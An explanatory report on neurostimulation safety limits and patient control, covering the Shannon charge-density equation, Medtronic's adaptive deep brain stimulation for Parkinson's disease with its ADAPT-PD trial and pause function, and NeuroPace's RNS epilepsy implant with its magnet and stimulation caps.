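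The data behind Shannon's equation came mainly from experiments by McCreery and colleagues, according to *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation*. Li, Frederick and colleagues (2024) report in *NeurostimML* that the electrodes measured 0.01 to 0.5 cm² and lay over the cortex of cats. The proposed boundary fell between *k* = 1.5 and *k* = 2.0. Shannon offered the equation for a much more modest purpose than it now serves, "as an initial framework for designing future animal safety studies".

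Because *D* equals *Q*/*A*, the equation can be rearranged to give the greatest permitted charge for any contact:

*Q*max = √(*A* × 10^*k*)

For a contact of 0.06 cm², *k* = 1.5 permits 1.38 µC (23 µC/cm²) and *k* = 2.0 permits 2.45 µC (41 µC/cm²). The DBS limit of 30 µC/cm² falls between these densities, at a *k* of about 1.73. This agreement is expected, since the limit rests on much of the same research. Kuncel and Grill explain that it was set by using animal studies published between 1975 and 1990 to find the largest charge on a 0.06 cm² contact that stayed out of the damaging region.

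They call the basis for the limit "questionable", for three reasons. First, the animal experiments used pulse rates far below those of DBS, and the damage threshold depends on the rate. Second, post-mortem studies of patients found little harm, including only mild scarring in eight people who had received stimulation for up to 70 months, but those patients had received much less charge than the limit allows. These results confirm that low doses are safe but do not test the limit itself. Third, charge does not spread evenly over a contact. In a model of a standard contact at 3 volts, about a quarter of the surface carried more than the average current density, which peaked where the metal meets the insulation. A contact whose average is just under the limit can therefore exceed it at the edges.

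### Small electrodes and missing variables

The doubts are greater for smaller electrodes. Boston Scientific's directional leads steer current towards one side using contacts of 1.5 square millimetres, a quarter of the standard size. If all the current passes through one contact, 3 mA at 60 µs delivers 12 µC/cm², and 7.5 mA at the same pulse width reaches the warning level. Shannon's equation would allow such a contact more, about 69 µC/cm², with *k* = 1.85, a value that many researchers use.

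Microelectrodes make it harder to set a charge limit that is both safe and useful. Cogan and colleagues examined whether the Shannon equation is adequate for setting safety thresholds in a 2016 review, which Vatsyayan and colleagues (2021) discuss. Because experiments found damage at levels considered safe under the equation, researchers now often use a separate bound of 4 nanocoulombs (nC) per phase for contacts smaller than 2,000 square micrometres. For a contact of exactly that size, Shannon's equation with *k* = 1.85 would permit about 38 nC, more than nine times the bound, while a flat limit of 30 µC/cm² would permit only 0.6 nC. Neither is much use for a working device. *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation* reports that restoring sensation or movement takes 3 to 10 nC, so even the 4 nC bound may rule out useful doses.

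The equation can also be too strict. Li and colleagues cite work on cochlear implants in which long-term stimulation above 100 µC/cm² did not reduce auditory nerve function. The electrode's material also matters. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* reports no stimulation damage in living tissue at up to 255 µC/cm² from a coated electrode near the carotid artery. The equation would put the threshold for an uncoated electrode at about 90 µC/cm².

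Li and colleagues tested the equation against 385 results from 58 studies of the brain and other nerves. Its best accuracy was 63.9%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Most of its errors classed damaging settings as safe. At *k* = 1.85 it did this for roughly two-thirds of the damaging settings, and adding the 30 µC/cm² and 4 nC bounds hardly helped. The results show that charge and charge density alone predict damage poorly when a device is used under conditions that differ from those of the original experiments. They don't give the error rate for a standard DBS contact, because the studies cover many electrode types and species.

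The same researchers trained a random forest model to predict damage from 12 features, including waveform shape, pulse rate and total daily charge. It classified 88.3% of the test results correctly, but the test set held only 77 results. The researchers also split the data at random, so results from one laboratory's experiment could appear in both the training and test sets. The model may do worse on a new kind of device. It is for people planning stimulation and does not control an implant.

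### What a limit on tissue damage leaves open

*Spatial Transcriptomics as a Novel Approach to Redefine Electrical Stimulation Safety* points out that these limits come from experiments in which tissue was examined for signs of damage after the animal died. A dose that changed an animal's behaviour but left its cells intact would have counted as safe.

At 3 mA and 60 µs, DBS can change how a person moves, as intended, at a tenth of the charge density that triggers the warning. Clinicians who test it for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder intend a therapeutic dose to change mood and thought. Unwanted effects can also appear below the warning level. Kuncel and Grill cite a study in which side effects became more common above 3 to 4 volts when current flowed from a single contact to the implant's case. With 60 µs pulses and the cautious 500-ohm assumption, 4 volts gives a charge density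 of 8 µC/cm².

In the rat study of the amygdala, a region involved in fear and emotion, researchers kept the current at or below 100 microamperes because earlier work had linked currents above 150 microamperes to seizure-like discharges. On the electrode they used, 150 microamperes would produce a charge density of about 19 µC/cm², so a current that disturbed the brain's activity could still have stayed under a limit of 30 µC/cm².

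None of this establishes the charge density at which a person's mood or judgement changes, and there is probably no single figure. Stimulation that stays under the tissue limit may therefore still affect the user's decisions.

### What a limit on agency would have to bound

Amplitude is the obvious candidate, mainly because it determines how far stimulation reaches. The current needed to excite a nerve fibre rises with the square of its distance, *R*, from the contact:

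*I*th = *I*0 + *cR*²

Here *I*0 is the threshold next to the contact and *c* is a constant. Animal studies that Kuncel and Grill cite found effects up to 5 mm away at 3 mA. The subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, is small and surrounded by large fibre tracts, so a modest increase in current may recruit another pathway as well as stimulating the intended one more strongly.

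Capping the amplitude is not enough if the pulse width can change. The threshold current also depends on pulse width:

*I*th = *I*rh × (1 + *T*ch / *PW*)

*I*rh is the threshold current for an extremely long pulse, and *T*ch, the chronaxie, is the pulse width at which the threshold is twice that value. With a chronaxie of 65 µs, an estimate for tremor relief in the thalamus, doubling the pulse width from 60 to 120 µs lowers the threshold current by about 26% but raises the charge needed by 48%. Two settings with the same charge density can therefore excite different sets of neurons, so charge density, which is limited to protect tissue, is a poor measure of the effect on the person.

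The location of stimulation can matter more than its current or charge. In work by Yelnik and colleagues that Kuncel and Grill describe, stimulation in or beside the outer part of the globus pallidus, a movement centre deep in the brain, improved arm movement at 13 of 14 contacts. Stimulation in the inner part made arm movement worse at 11 of 12. A limit of 3 mA would apply equally to all of these contacts. If an algorithm could choose between contacts, a limit meant to protect agency would have to specify which ones the algorithm may use and set a separate range for each.

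Limiting how fast the current can change would give the user time to notice an effect and object. Percept's adaptive function lets the clinician choose ramps lasting from 250 milliseconds to 30 minutes. But the right speed depends on how quickly the effect appears. Stimulation relieves rigidity within a minute, takes hours or days to have its full effect on slowness of movement, and may take months in dystonia. With a 250-millisecond ramp, the current could reach its upper limit before the user felt anything, and for the slower effects even a 30-minute ramp would make no practical difference. A user who wants less stimulation also needs it to fall quickly, although an abrupt fall can bring symptoms back.

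Neither Shannon's equation nor the 30 µC/cm² limit includes the daily dose. Both treat one pulse per second and 130 pulses per second as the same. Continuous stimulation at 3 mA, 60 µs and 130 pulses per second delivers

0.18 µC × 130 × 86,400 ≈ 2.0 coulombs a day

through each active contact. In Li and colleagues' data, daily charge was the second most important feature for predicting damage, after waveform shape. Its effect on agency is unknown. Some epilepsy implants cap the number of stimulation episodes, which limits the total more directly than a maximum amplitude does.

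There appears to be no validated limit of this kind for any of these quantities. Engineers can make a learned controller search only within fixed bounds, but someone must first know where to set them. For tissue damage, researchers can at least agree on what they are measuring. When two of Li's colleagues independently graded damage on a scale from 0 to 4, their scores correlated at 0.88. A limit on agency would need a comparably reliable measure, taken at several doses in the same person, with both the person and the assessor blind to the dose. It would also require a judgement about how much change is too much, and some change has to be allowed in someone who has an implant to relieve depression.

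The nearest substitute is the range set by the clinician. The FDA document requires clinicians to base the upper and lower limits of adaptive stimulation on "safe levels for each patient", but they must find those levels themselves. Kuncel and Grill describe most programming guidelines as vague, with clinicians turning settings up until the effects are desirable. Clinicians can catch slurred speech or a muscle contraction this way during the appointment, but they could miss a change in judgement that develops over the following week or that the patient does not recognise, even at a setting well inside the limits.

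## Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease and its pause control

In February 2025 the FDA approved BrainSense Adaptive DBS, software that lets Medtronic's Percept implants adjust the amplitude of their own stimulation in people with Parkinson's disease. Medtronic had sold it in Japan since May 2020 and in Europe since January 2025. According to Florin and Kühn (2026), regulatory approval has allowed adaptive DBS to enter routine clinical practice. The algorithm follows a fixed rule and does not learn. The only new control the software gives the patient is a pause.

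### Two threshold rules

The implant measures signal power in a band that the clinician selects between 8 and 30 Hz. This range covers beta and the slower alpha rhythms because some patients have a useful peak that extends into alpha. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, set up the system in eight patients in Berlin and chose a band 5 Hz wide around each peak.

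The clinician also chooses between a dual-threshold and a single-threshold mode. The dual-threshold mode keeps the amplitude constant while the reading is between the two thresholds. The single-threshold mode has no such range, so the amplitude is nearly always rising, falling or at one of its limits.

A reading must stay beyond a threshold for a set time, called the onset duration, before the amplitude changes. The clinician can set the onset duration to up to 30 seconds in single-threshold mode and up to 6 minutes in dual-threshold mode. The amplitude then ramps up or down over a period the clinician also sets.

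The two modes work on different timescales. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, a methods paper for Medtronic's main trial, explains that the single-threshold mode is meant to shorten long bursts of beta activity, which researchers associate with worse symptoms. The dual-threshold mode follows the slower changes in beta power as one dose of medication wears off and the next takes effect. In the trial, the median ramp time was 250 milliseconds in both directions in single-threshold mode, and 2.5 minutes upwards and 5 minutes downwards in dual-threshold mode.

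*Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?* gives a usual onset time of 200 to 500 milliseconds for single-threshold control. Including the ramp, stimulation can move from one limit to the other in under a second, so a patient can object only afterwards, to the pattern of changes.

Both modes keep stimulation within limits set by the clinician. In the trial, the gap between the lowest and highest amplitudes averaged 0.8 mA in single-threshold mode and 0.9 mA in dual-threshold mode. In the Berlin patients who stayed on adaptive stimulation, it averaged 0.58 mA. Small differences within these narrow ranges matter. One Berlin patient's tremor returned when the current fell to 2.2 mA, so the team raised the lower limit to 2.4 mA.

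### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A clinician sets a woman's implant to dual-threshold mode with thresholds of 20 and 30, in arbitrary units of beta power. Stimulation can vary between 1.8 and 2.8 mA, and it goes to 2.4 mA if she pauses the algorithm. On Monday the algorithm works as intended. By Friday her beta readings have drifted down to 60% of their Monday values, although her symptoms and medication have not changed.

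The table gives the amplitude after each ramp has finished. For simplicity, it ignores the effect of stimulation on beta power.

| Time | Her condition | Monday reading | Monday amplitude | Friday reading | Friday amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 | Asleep | 15 | 1.8 mA | 9 | 1.8 mA |
| 7:30 | Stiff and slow before her first tablet | 36 | 2.8 mA | 21.6 | 1.8 mA |
| 9:30 | Moving well, tablet working | 18 | 1.8 mA | 10.8 | 1.8 mA |
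| 12:30 | Stiff again as the tablet wears off | 34 | 2.8 mA | 20.4 | 1.8 mA |
| 13:30 | Next tablet starting to work | 25 | 2.8 mA | 15 | 1.8 mA |

On Friday the readings never exceed 30, so the current can fall but not rise. She wakes up stiff and gets 1 mA less than she did on Monday. No component has failed, and the amplitude has stayed within the clinician's limits all day.

If she pauses the algorithm at 7:45, the current goes to 2.4 mA, which is better than 1.8 mA but still less than she had at that hour on Monday. By 9:30, when her tablet is working, 2.4 mA may be too much and could cause dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that too much medication or stimulation can cause. If she then ends the pause, the current returns to 1.8 mA and stays there, because the thresholds are still wrong. She can't change them herself, but her clinician could restore Monday's pattern by lowering them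 to 12 and 18.

Busch and colleagues saw this kind of drift in 3 of the 16 brain hemispheres they studied. Beta power shifted over several days, which led to periods of inadequate adjustment and made the thresholds harder to set. Beta power also falls during sleep, and if the upper threshold is too high, stimulation may not rise again when the patient gets up.

### What the pause does

The patient can pause adaptive therapy from the same app that turns stimulation on and off. The current then moves to a fixed level the clinician has programmed.

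*Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* gives the settings of one man who had used beta-based adaptive stimulation for about three months. On the left side of his brain, the algorithm could vary the current between 0.8 and 1.2 mA, and the pause level was 1.0 mA. On the right, the range was 0.9 to 1.4 mA and the pause level was 1.2 mA. Each pause level was at or near the middle of its range, a compromise between the hours when he needed the most and the least stimulation.

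The patient cannot change the frequency band, the thresholds, the amplitude limits, the onset duration, the ramps or the pause level. In some ways this is less control than the arrows can give a patient on continuous stimulation. Under adaptive stimulation, the patient can leave it running as programmed, switch to one fixed amplitude or stop. Clinicians can give the patient more choice by storing a continuous program as another option. Busch and colleagues had to change some patients' settings before sensing could start, and they sent patients home with the option to return to their previous program if they got worse.

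When the FDA approved adaptive stimulation, it listed the pause first among the measures that reduce the risks, and concluded that "patients will always have the ability to pause aDBS therapy". "Always" is too strong, because the patient needs a charged handset and communicator and has to remember how to use them. The trial excluded people who could not operate the programmer and those whose caregivers could not. The patient also has to suspect that the algorithm is causing the symptoms, which is difficult because stiffness from a drifting threshold feels much like stiffness from taking a tablet late.

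People in the trial needed the pause mostly at the beginning. During setup, 25 people had a total of 48 visits for stimulation-related problems that involved a temporary pause or suspension. The number of visits fell to 10 in the one-month evaluation phases, 10 in the following ten months and 5 after that. These figures do not separate pauses that patients started at home from those that staff made at the clinic, so they do not establish how well patients could use the pause on their own.

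### Artefacts and feedback loops

In *Concurrent stimulation and sensing in bi-directional brain interfaces*, Ansó, Benjaber and colleagues (2022) explain that artefacts, electrical disturbances from other sources, can reach millivolts and be much larger than the brain signal that drives the rule. They tested the Summit RC+S, an experimental Medtronic implant, in people with movement disorders and examined artefacts from the heartbeat and from changes in stimulation.

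Changes in stimulation can trap the algorithm in a loop. A rapid change in current produces electrical noise across many frequencies, some of it in the band the implant is measuring. If the algorithm treats that noise as beta power, it changes the current again and creates more noise. Ansó and colleagues found that a badly configured system could make stimulation swing up and down in this way regardless of the patient's condition. Their remedies include changing the current more slowly and briefly ignoring the signal after each change. Percept has a similar setting, with a default of 550 milliseconds in single-threshold mode and 2 seconds in dual-threshold mode.

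Adaptive stimulation can also form a feedback loop with the patient's movements. Movement may produce artefacts that resemble high beta power, as Busch and colleagues confirmed by recording one patient while she walked and then rested. In someone with dyskinesia, involuntary movements could raise the reading, which could increase the stimulation and make the dyskinesia worse. To address this, the team sensed only from the side of the patient's brain with fewer artefacts, lowered the upper amplitude limit and lengthened the onset duration to 3.6 seconds.

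In this case the upper limit kept a false reading from raising the dose further. Some faults require a ban rather than a limit. If a patient has two implanted stimulators, one may detect the other's pulses and respond to them, so the labelling prohibits adaptive stimulation in patients with more than one.

### Fallback when the signal fails

The FDA summary describes no automatic fallback to the fixed level. The only return to continuous stimulation it describes is the pause, which a person has to start. Medtronic assessed what would happen if electromagnetic interference prevented the implant from detecting the signal, and the FDA accepted that tests showed the risks were adequately controlled. The summary does not explain what the implant does in that situation.

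Without a separate fallback, the threshold rule raises the current to the upper limit when a reading is falsely high and reduces it to the lower limit when a reading is falsely low. These amplitude limits then act as fallback settings, though a clinician may never have intended either as a long-term dose.

The lower limit is the weaker of the two for this purpose. Busch and colleagues recommend testing it while the patient's medication is working and choosing an amplitude that does not cause dyskinesia, which suits the patient's best hours. In four of their eight patients, limits chosen this way were too low whenever the thresholds were not yet following beta power properly, so they also recommend finding the minimum effective amplitude without medication. The lower limit would then have to work when the medication has worn off and the signal has failed.

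A pause level avoids this problem only if someone keeps it up to date. Parkinson's disease progresses and doctors change the medication, so an amplitude that worked last year may now be too weak. The patient may not notice this while adaptive stimulation is running. In the trial, the algorithm ran 97% to 99% of the time on average, so a patient could go months without feeling the pause level. They might first discover that it is too weak when they pause the algorithm because something is already wrong.

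Setting up adaptive stimulation can also make the old continuous dose out of date. The implant can sense only with certain contacts and settings, so the Berlin team first had to change the existing configuration in 7 of the 16 hemispheres. One patient's stimulation rate went from 85 to 125 pulses per second. An amplitude that suited the earlier rate or contact may not suit the new one. Clinicians could guard against this by testing the pause level at each programming visit, ideally both with and without medication.

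### The ADAPT-PD trial

The main evidence comes from ADAPT-PD, a Medtronic-sponsored trial at ten centres in the US, Canada, the Netherlands and France. Every participant already had a Percept implant, stable medication and continuous stimulation that worked. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (*JAMA Neurology*, 2025), by Helen Bronte-Stewart of Stanford University and colleagues, reports the results. The FDA summary covers the trial in more detail.

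Participants spent about a month on their usual continuous stimulation and kept symptom diaries. Clinicians then had up to two months to set up both adaptive modes. Participants who found both acceptable used each for a month, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who could use only one mode used it for a month. Afterwards, participants could continue with the mode they preferred for about ten months.

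The main results concern a primary group of 68 people. Another 17 had leads that steer the current in one direction.

| Stage | Primary group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 68 | 85 |
| Completed the month of continuous stimulation | 53 | 70 |
| Took part in setup | 52 | 68 |
| Evaluated on at least one adaptive mode | 45 | 60 |
| Continued into long-term follow-up | 44 | 59 |

A third of the primary group dropped out before the evaluation. The most common reason across both groups was a signal too weak or contaminated to use. Others left because of travel, the burden of the study or having to go without medication during tests. Two people left because they felt better on continuous stimulation or tolerated neither adaptive mode.

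The measure of success was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, the hours in which a patient moves well without disruptive involuntary movements. Patients recorded their condition every half hour for at least three days. A patient counted as a success even if this time was up to two hours a day shorter under adaptive stimulation.

This threshold replaced a less strict one. During its review, the FDA found that the originally planned threshold depended on how widely the patients' results varied, which made a false positive more likely. Because the replacement came after the data, the FDA treated the results as descriptive and ruled out formal statistical tests.

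| Result | Single threshold | Dual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 35 | 40 |
| Met the success criterion | 78.9% | 91.0% |
| Met it when the analysis includes patients who had rejected the mode during setup | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Change in good "on" time per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| Change in "off" time, when symptoms return, per day | −0.7 hours | −1.6 hours |
| Preferred it to their earlier continuous stimulation | 22 of 33 | 28 of 40 |

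The third row of the table gives a better idea of what a new patient can expect. The main analysis left out people who tried a mode and found it less effective than continuous stimulation or hard to tolerate. Including them lowers the success rate by 12 to 15 percentage points. For single-threshold mode, the lower confidence bound then falls to 46.0%, below the trial's goal of 50%.

The 1.3-hour gain in dual-threshold mode exceeds the one-hour change that clinicians consider meaningful, but the gain in single-threshold mode does not.

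### How far the comparison can be trusted

All of these gains come from an open-label comparison. Patients knew whether they were on continuous stimulation or the new adaptive therapy, and they filled in the diaries themselves. Continuous stimulation always came first. Expectation, extra attention from the clinic or a chance improvement after a bad month could each have contributed to the 1.3 hours. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* calls the results "significant and clinically meaningful" while acknowledging that the comparisons were unblinded. The FDA concluded more narrowly that some carefully selected patients may benefit, but that the trial cannot establish that adaptive stimulation is better.

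Other measures give little support for a large benefit. Quality-of-life scores hardly changed from the baseline on continuous stimulation during the following year. Patients were blinded only to which adaptive mode they were using, and neither mode was clearly better. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* overview reports that 11 patients preferred the dual mode, 10 preferred the single mode, 6 preferred neither and 1 didn't know.

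The same overview advertises that 98% of patients "preferred" adaptive stimulation after 30 days. That figure matches the 44 of 45 who continued into long-term follow-up. It measures how many chose to stay in the study, which patients had to leave if they chose continuous stimulation. When investigators asked patients directly which therapy they preferred, the results were good but well short of 98%: 67% chose single-threshold and 70% chose dual-threshold stimulation over their old settings.

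Retention also fell slightly after the evaluation phase. Four people across both groups left because they preferred continuous stimulation. Doctors withdrew two more, one because adaptive stimulation was not controlling the symptoms and the other after a fall that followed higher stimulation settings.

### Side effects during setup

Stimulation-related side effects were most common during the setup of adaptive stimulation. During screening and the month of continuous stimulation that followed, 4 of 85 people (4.7%) had one. During setup, 39 of 70 (55.7%) did, most often dyskinesia or a worsening of Parkinson's symptoms. The proportion fell to 28.3% in the evaluation phase and stayed about the same in the longer phases that followed.

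This comparison somewhat exaggerates the risk of adaptive stimulation. Setup lasted about twice as long as the baseline month, and the trial recorded an adverse event whenever a patient's complaint led to reprogramming. Clinicians had already adjusted the continuous settings in this way before the study began. Medtronic argues that similar problems occur when clinicians first program continuous stimulation. This is plausible, but the trial had no newly implanted group for comparison.

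HMP Global Learning Network's *Personalized, Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Effective in Patients With PD*, a news report on the journal paper, lists 60 such events during setup. This is probably lower than the FDA summary's 75 because the paper covers only the 68 people in the primary group. Reprogramming resolved all 60 except one case of insomnia, which did not seriously affect the patient.

Patients therefore depended heavily on access to a clinic. The FDA recommends regular follow-up for at least the first two months and prompt unscheduled appointments. A patient who can pause but must wait weeks for an appointment will spend those weeks at the pause level, so setting that level accurately matters most where clinics are hardest to reach.

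### Conflicting claims about energy

Adaptive stimulation is meant to save energy by lowering the current when the patient needs less. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* cites a pooled analysis of 19 early studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, which found an energy reduction of about 55%. ADAPT-PD found a much smaller reduction, and accounts of its results disagree.

Medtronic's overview reports an average drop of 22.3 microwatts in each mode, or 15% in single-threshold mode and 13% in dual-threshold mode, and describes the objective as met. The FDA gives the same figures but calls the reductions clinically insignificant. HMP Global Learning Network reports the 15% reduction in single-threshold mode but no difference in dual-threshold mode.

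The FDA's standard errors suggest a way to reconcile these accounts. In single-threshold mode, a rough 95% interval for the change is −39 to −6 microwatts. In dual-threshold mode, patients varied more and the interval is about −44 to −1. That barely excludes zero, so a slightly different analysis could show no detectable difference. The safest reading is that single-threshold mode delivered somewhat less energy and that the saving in dual-threshold mode is uncertain.

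Neither figure is the same as longer battery life. The energy calculation covers what the implant delivers through the leads:

energy = current² × pulse rate × pulse width × impedance

Delivered energy does not include the power needed for sensing and computation. Single-threshold mode samples the signal 20 times a second, compared with 5 in dual-threshold mode. Despite the lower delivered energy, the median patient's battery life fell by 4% a year in single-threshold mode, while it rose by 5% a year in dual-threshold mode. Savings this small are a weak reason for a patient to accept an algorithm they dislike.

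### Results outside the trial

In the Berlin study, the system needed repeated adjustment in ordinary clinical practice. Busch and colleagues put all eight patients on dual-threshold mode and needed between 4 and 13 visits per patient, 7.8 on average, to reach satisfactory settings or give up. In ADAPT-PD, setting up both modes took an average of 4.1 visits. At the first follow-up in Berlin, stimulation was stuck at its upper or lower limit in 6 of the 16 hemispheres, and the team had to change the thresholds.

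One of these cases resembles the invented example. The team set a patient's thresholds from a recording made in the clinic because they had no data from home. The thresholds were too high because a few minutes in the clinic did not represent the patient's beta power over a normal day. As a result, stimulation stayed at its lower limit while the patient still had symptoms.

Patients rated themselves on a phone app up to six times a day, for about two weeks on each type of stimulation. Average well-being rose from 5.92 to 6.73 on a nine-point scale. Movement also seemed to improve, though the change could have been due to chance. Tremor and dyskinesia did not change for the group as a whole, but dyskinesia became significantly worse in two patients and better in one. The study was small and, like ADAPT-PD, unblinded.

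Six of the eight patients stayed on adaptive stimulation for more than four months. Of the other two, one had only minor complaints to begin with and found the extra visits too much trouble. The second returned to continuous stimulation because of persistent problems with walking, even though their app ratings for well-being and movement had improved. An algorithm or clinician relying on those ratings would have kept this patient on adaptive stimulation, but the patient was free to give more weight to walking.

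Benjamin Stecher, who has Parkinson's disease and had long advocated adaptive stimulation, describes a worse experience in Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026). For several weeks, he writes, his stimulator often dropped to the lowest amplitude his clinicians had allowed, a level suited to sleep. He moved more slowly, slurred his speech, froze more often and fell a few times. He attributes this to an algorithm that "rails low" when it does not detect a strong enough beta signal. In September 2026 he announced that he had returned to continuous stimulation.

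This is one patient's report. Stecher published no recordings with it, and a change in his disease or medication might explain some of the symptoms. He also wrote just after switching back to continuous stimulation, too early to know whether it would prevent further falls. But Busch and colleagues found and corrected the same fault in their patients, so his explanation is credible.

His other complaint is that adaptive stimulation left him dependent on the clinic for every change, whereas he could make minor adjustments himself under continuous stimulation. He wants patients to be able to adjust some of the algorithm's range. Letting them change the thresholds would be risky, since the effect might not show until hours later. Letting them raise the lower amplitude limit slightly, within a range the clinician had approved, would be much closer to the adjustments that patients on continuous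 stimulation already make. It might have given Stecher enough current during the day while keeping him on the algorithm.

He does say the system is easy to switch to continuous stimulation, though he felt guilty about the hours his clinical team had spent on the adaptive settings. Such guilt is a small deterrent to using a veto, even when the control is easy to use.

Stecher's post includes a reply from the neurologist Alfonso Fasano, who says that adaptive DBS can "do more than just detect Beta frequencies" and that clinicians are learning new ways to use it. Fasano's reply answers Stecher's criticism that the field relies too heavily on one signal but does not address his request for finer control.

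## An epilepsy implant that decides when to stimulate

The RNS System, an epilepsy implant from the US company NeuroPace, stimulates only when it detects a pattern of brain activity that the patient's doctor has chosen. Each stimulation lasts a fraction of a second, and the patient usually doesn't notice it. An adaptive Parkinson's stimulator, by contrast, delivers current almost all the time, and its algorithm changes only the strength.

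The FDA approved the system in 2013 for adults whose seizures start in one or two known places in the brain and continue despite at least two drugs. A surgeon fixes the implant into the skull, beneath the scalp, and connects it to one or two leads. Each lead has four electrodes that can sense and stimulate. Patients keep taking their epilepsy drugs, and NeuroPace's *RNS® System Patient Manual* (2025) warns that most will still have seizures.

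The implant follows fixed rules and does not learn. NeuroPace's online software for clinicians includes an AI tool, ECoG Assistant, which helps them review recordings and gives them a starting point for the detection settings. A clinician still has to choose the settings and load them into the implant.

### From detection to stimulation

At surgery, the team loads a default detector that reacts to any large change in the signal, and leaves stimulation off while the implant collects recordings. To build a detector for the patient, according to NeuroPace's *RNS® System Programming Manual* (2026), the clinician opens a stored recording and marks a three-second window near the start of an abnormal pattern. The software suggests a detector that fits the window and simulates it on the patient's other recordings, so the clinician can check that it reacts early to abnormal activity and ignores normal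 activity. The clinician can set up detection for up to four such patterns, two on each of two recording channels.

The detectors look for spikes, rhythmic activity or a change in the signal's power. One of the underlying tools compares the average size of the signal over the last one to four seconds, *S*, with its average size over the last minute or two, *L*. In simplified form, it detects an event when

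(*S* − *L*) / *L* > *θ*

where the threshold *θ* is typically between 37.5% and 100%. Because the rule compares the signal with its own recent level, a slow drift matters less than it does for a fixed beta threshold. If *S* and *L* both fall to 60% of their former values, the ratio stays the same.

When the implant detects abnormal activity, it delivers the first of up to five therapies, each made up of one or two bursts of pulses. It then checks again. If the activity has stopped, the episode ends. Otherwise, the implant delivers the next therapy. NeuroPace recommends starting with a 100-millisecond burst at 1 mA and 200 pulses per second, or 20 pulses in total. *A Review of Microelectronic Systems and Circuit Techniques for Electrical Neural Recording* gives typical currents of 1.5 to 3 mA and bursts of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

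### How often it stimulates

NeuroPace's manuals for clinicians state that its RNS System is not a seizure detection device. They advise settings that catch activity early, and describe the numerous detections that result as expected and acceptable. Many of those detections would probably never have led to a seizure that the patient noticed. The company's guide for patients, *The RNS® System* (2021), describes the implant as responding to "your specific seizure patterns", which might lead a patient to assume that it acts only when a seizure is starting.

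The daily number of stimulations depends heavily on how sensitive the clinician makes the detectors, so it can differ widely between patients. Suppose a hypothetical patient's implant treats 500 episodes in a day, and each ends after one therapy of two 100-millisecond bursts. The patient receives 100 seconds of stimulation, or 20,000 pulses at 200 pulses per second. Continuous deep brain stimulation at 130 pulses per second delivers about 11 million pulses a day. Even if all 500 episodes needed five therapies, the implant would stimulate for a little over eight minutes that day.

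Patients should not feel the stimulation. A few do when they first use the system, usually as a brief tingling in the scalp or head pain, and the doctor can generally stop it by changing the settings.

### The magnet

Patients can stop stimulation themselves only by holding a magnet over the implant, and normal operation resumes when they take it away. According to the NeuroPace manual, the only other way to stop stimulation is for the doctor to change the settings. Patients can also swipe the magnet across the implant for a count of three to save a recording, so that the doctor can later see what the brain was doing during a seizure. They cannot adjust the current, the detectors or the number of therapies.

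The magnet's stop function is on by default, but the clinician can disable it. One reason might be that a patient trying to mark a seizure could hold the magnet still and stop treatment when it is needed. With the function disabled, the patient cannot stop stimulation outside the clinic. Yet the FDA's approval summary, *NEUROPACE RNS SYSTEM*, advises against implanting the device in anyone who cannot operate the magnet or the home monitor and has nobody to help.

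The magnet differs in several ways from the pause on Medtronic's Percept.

| | RNS magnet | Percept pause |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Ends all stimulation | Moves the current to a fixed level |
| Duration | As long as the patient holds the magnet in place | Until the patient ends the pause |
| What it requires | The magnet and a free hand | A charged handset and communicator |
| If the patient forgets about it | Treatment resumes when the magnet moves away | The algorithm stays off |

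The magnet is better suited to an emergency because it has no battery to run down and no menu to search. Users must also hold it in place to keep stimulation off, which makes it hard to leave the treatment off by accident. But this also makes the magnet almost useless for longer refusals, since someone who wanted a night without stimulation would have to keep it against their head while they slept.

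Vagus nerve stimulators, which treat epilepsy through a nerve in the neck, come with a similar magnet. According to LivaNova's *VNS Therapy® Magnet*, patients can suspend stimulation while singing, speaking in public or exercising. They can also use the magnet to request an extra dose when they feel a seizure coming, which the RNS magnet does not allow. These patients have practical reasons to use the magnet because they can notice side effects and choose when to pause stimulation. Most RNS patients feel nothing that would help them judge when to stop it.

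Patients can also stop stimulation without knowing it. NeuroPace's *RNS System Physician Manual* warns that magnets in speakers, phones and power tools may prevent stimulation if they come within four inches of the implant.

### Caps on each episode and each day

Patients rarely have cause to intervene, so they rely more on automatic limits for protection. The programming software does not offer combinations of current and pulse width that would reach a charge density of 25 µC/cm², so the clinician cannot override this limit by ticking a box. The recommended starting dose is 0.5 µC/cm², with all four electrodes of a lead sharing the current.

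The limit of five therapies stops the implant from responding endlessly to one episode. Clinicians can also set a waiting period of up to 24 hours before the implant treats another episode, but this is off by default, and only four people in the main trial used it. A separate cap limits how many episodes the implant treats each day, and the count resets at a time the clinician chooses.

The daily cap limits unwanted stimulation, but it can also block stimulation the patient needs. Scanners that read electronic tags in shops and libraries can produce signals that the implant detects as brain activity, and it may stimulate in response. Suppose a patient usually has 450 episodes a day and a cap of 600, with the counter resetting at midnight. If false detections near a scanner use up the allowance by 8 p.m., the implant will not stimulate in response to real episodes for the next four hours.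 A clinician who knows when the patient's seizures tend to occur could reduce the risk by setting the reset time shortly before those hours.

### When a fault turns the implant off

Some faults cause the implant to reset into what NeuroPace calls "Passive Mode", in which it stops detecting, stimulating and storing new recordings. Electrosurgery, which uses electric current to cut or seal tissue, can cause a reset, and so can a battery at the end of its life. The clinician can reverse some resets by reprogramming the implant, but others are permanent and require a replacement.

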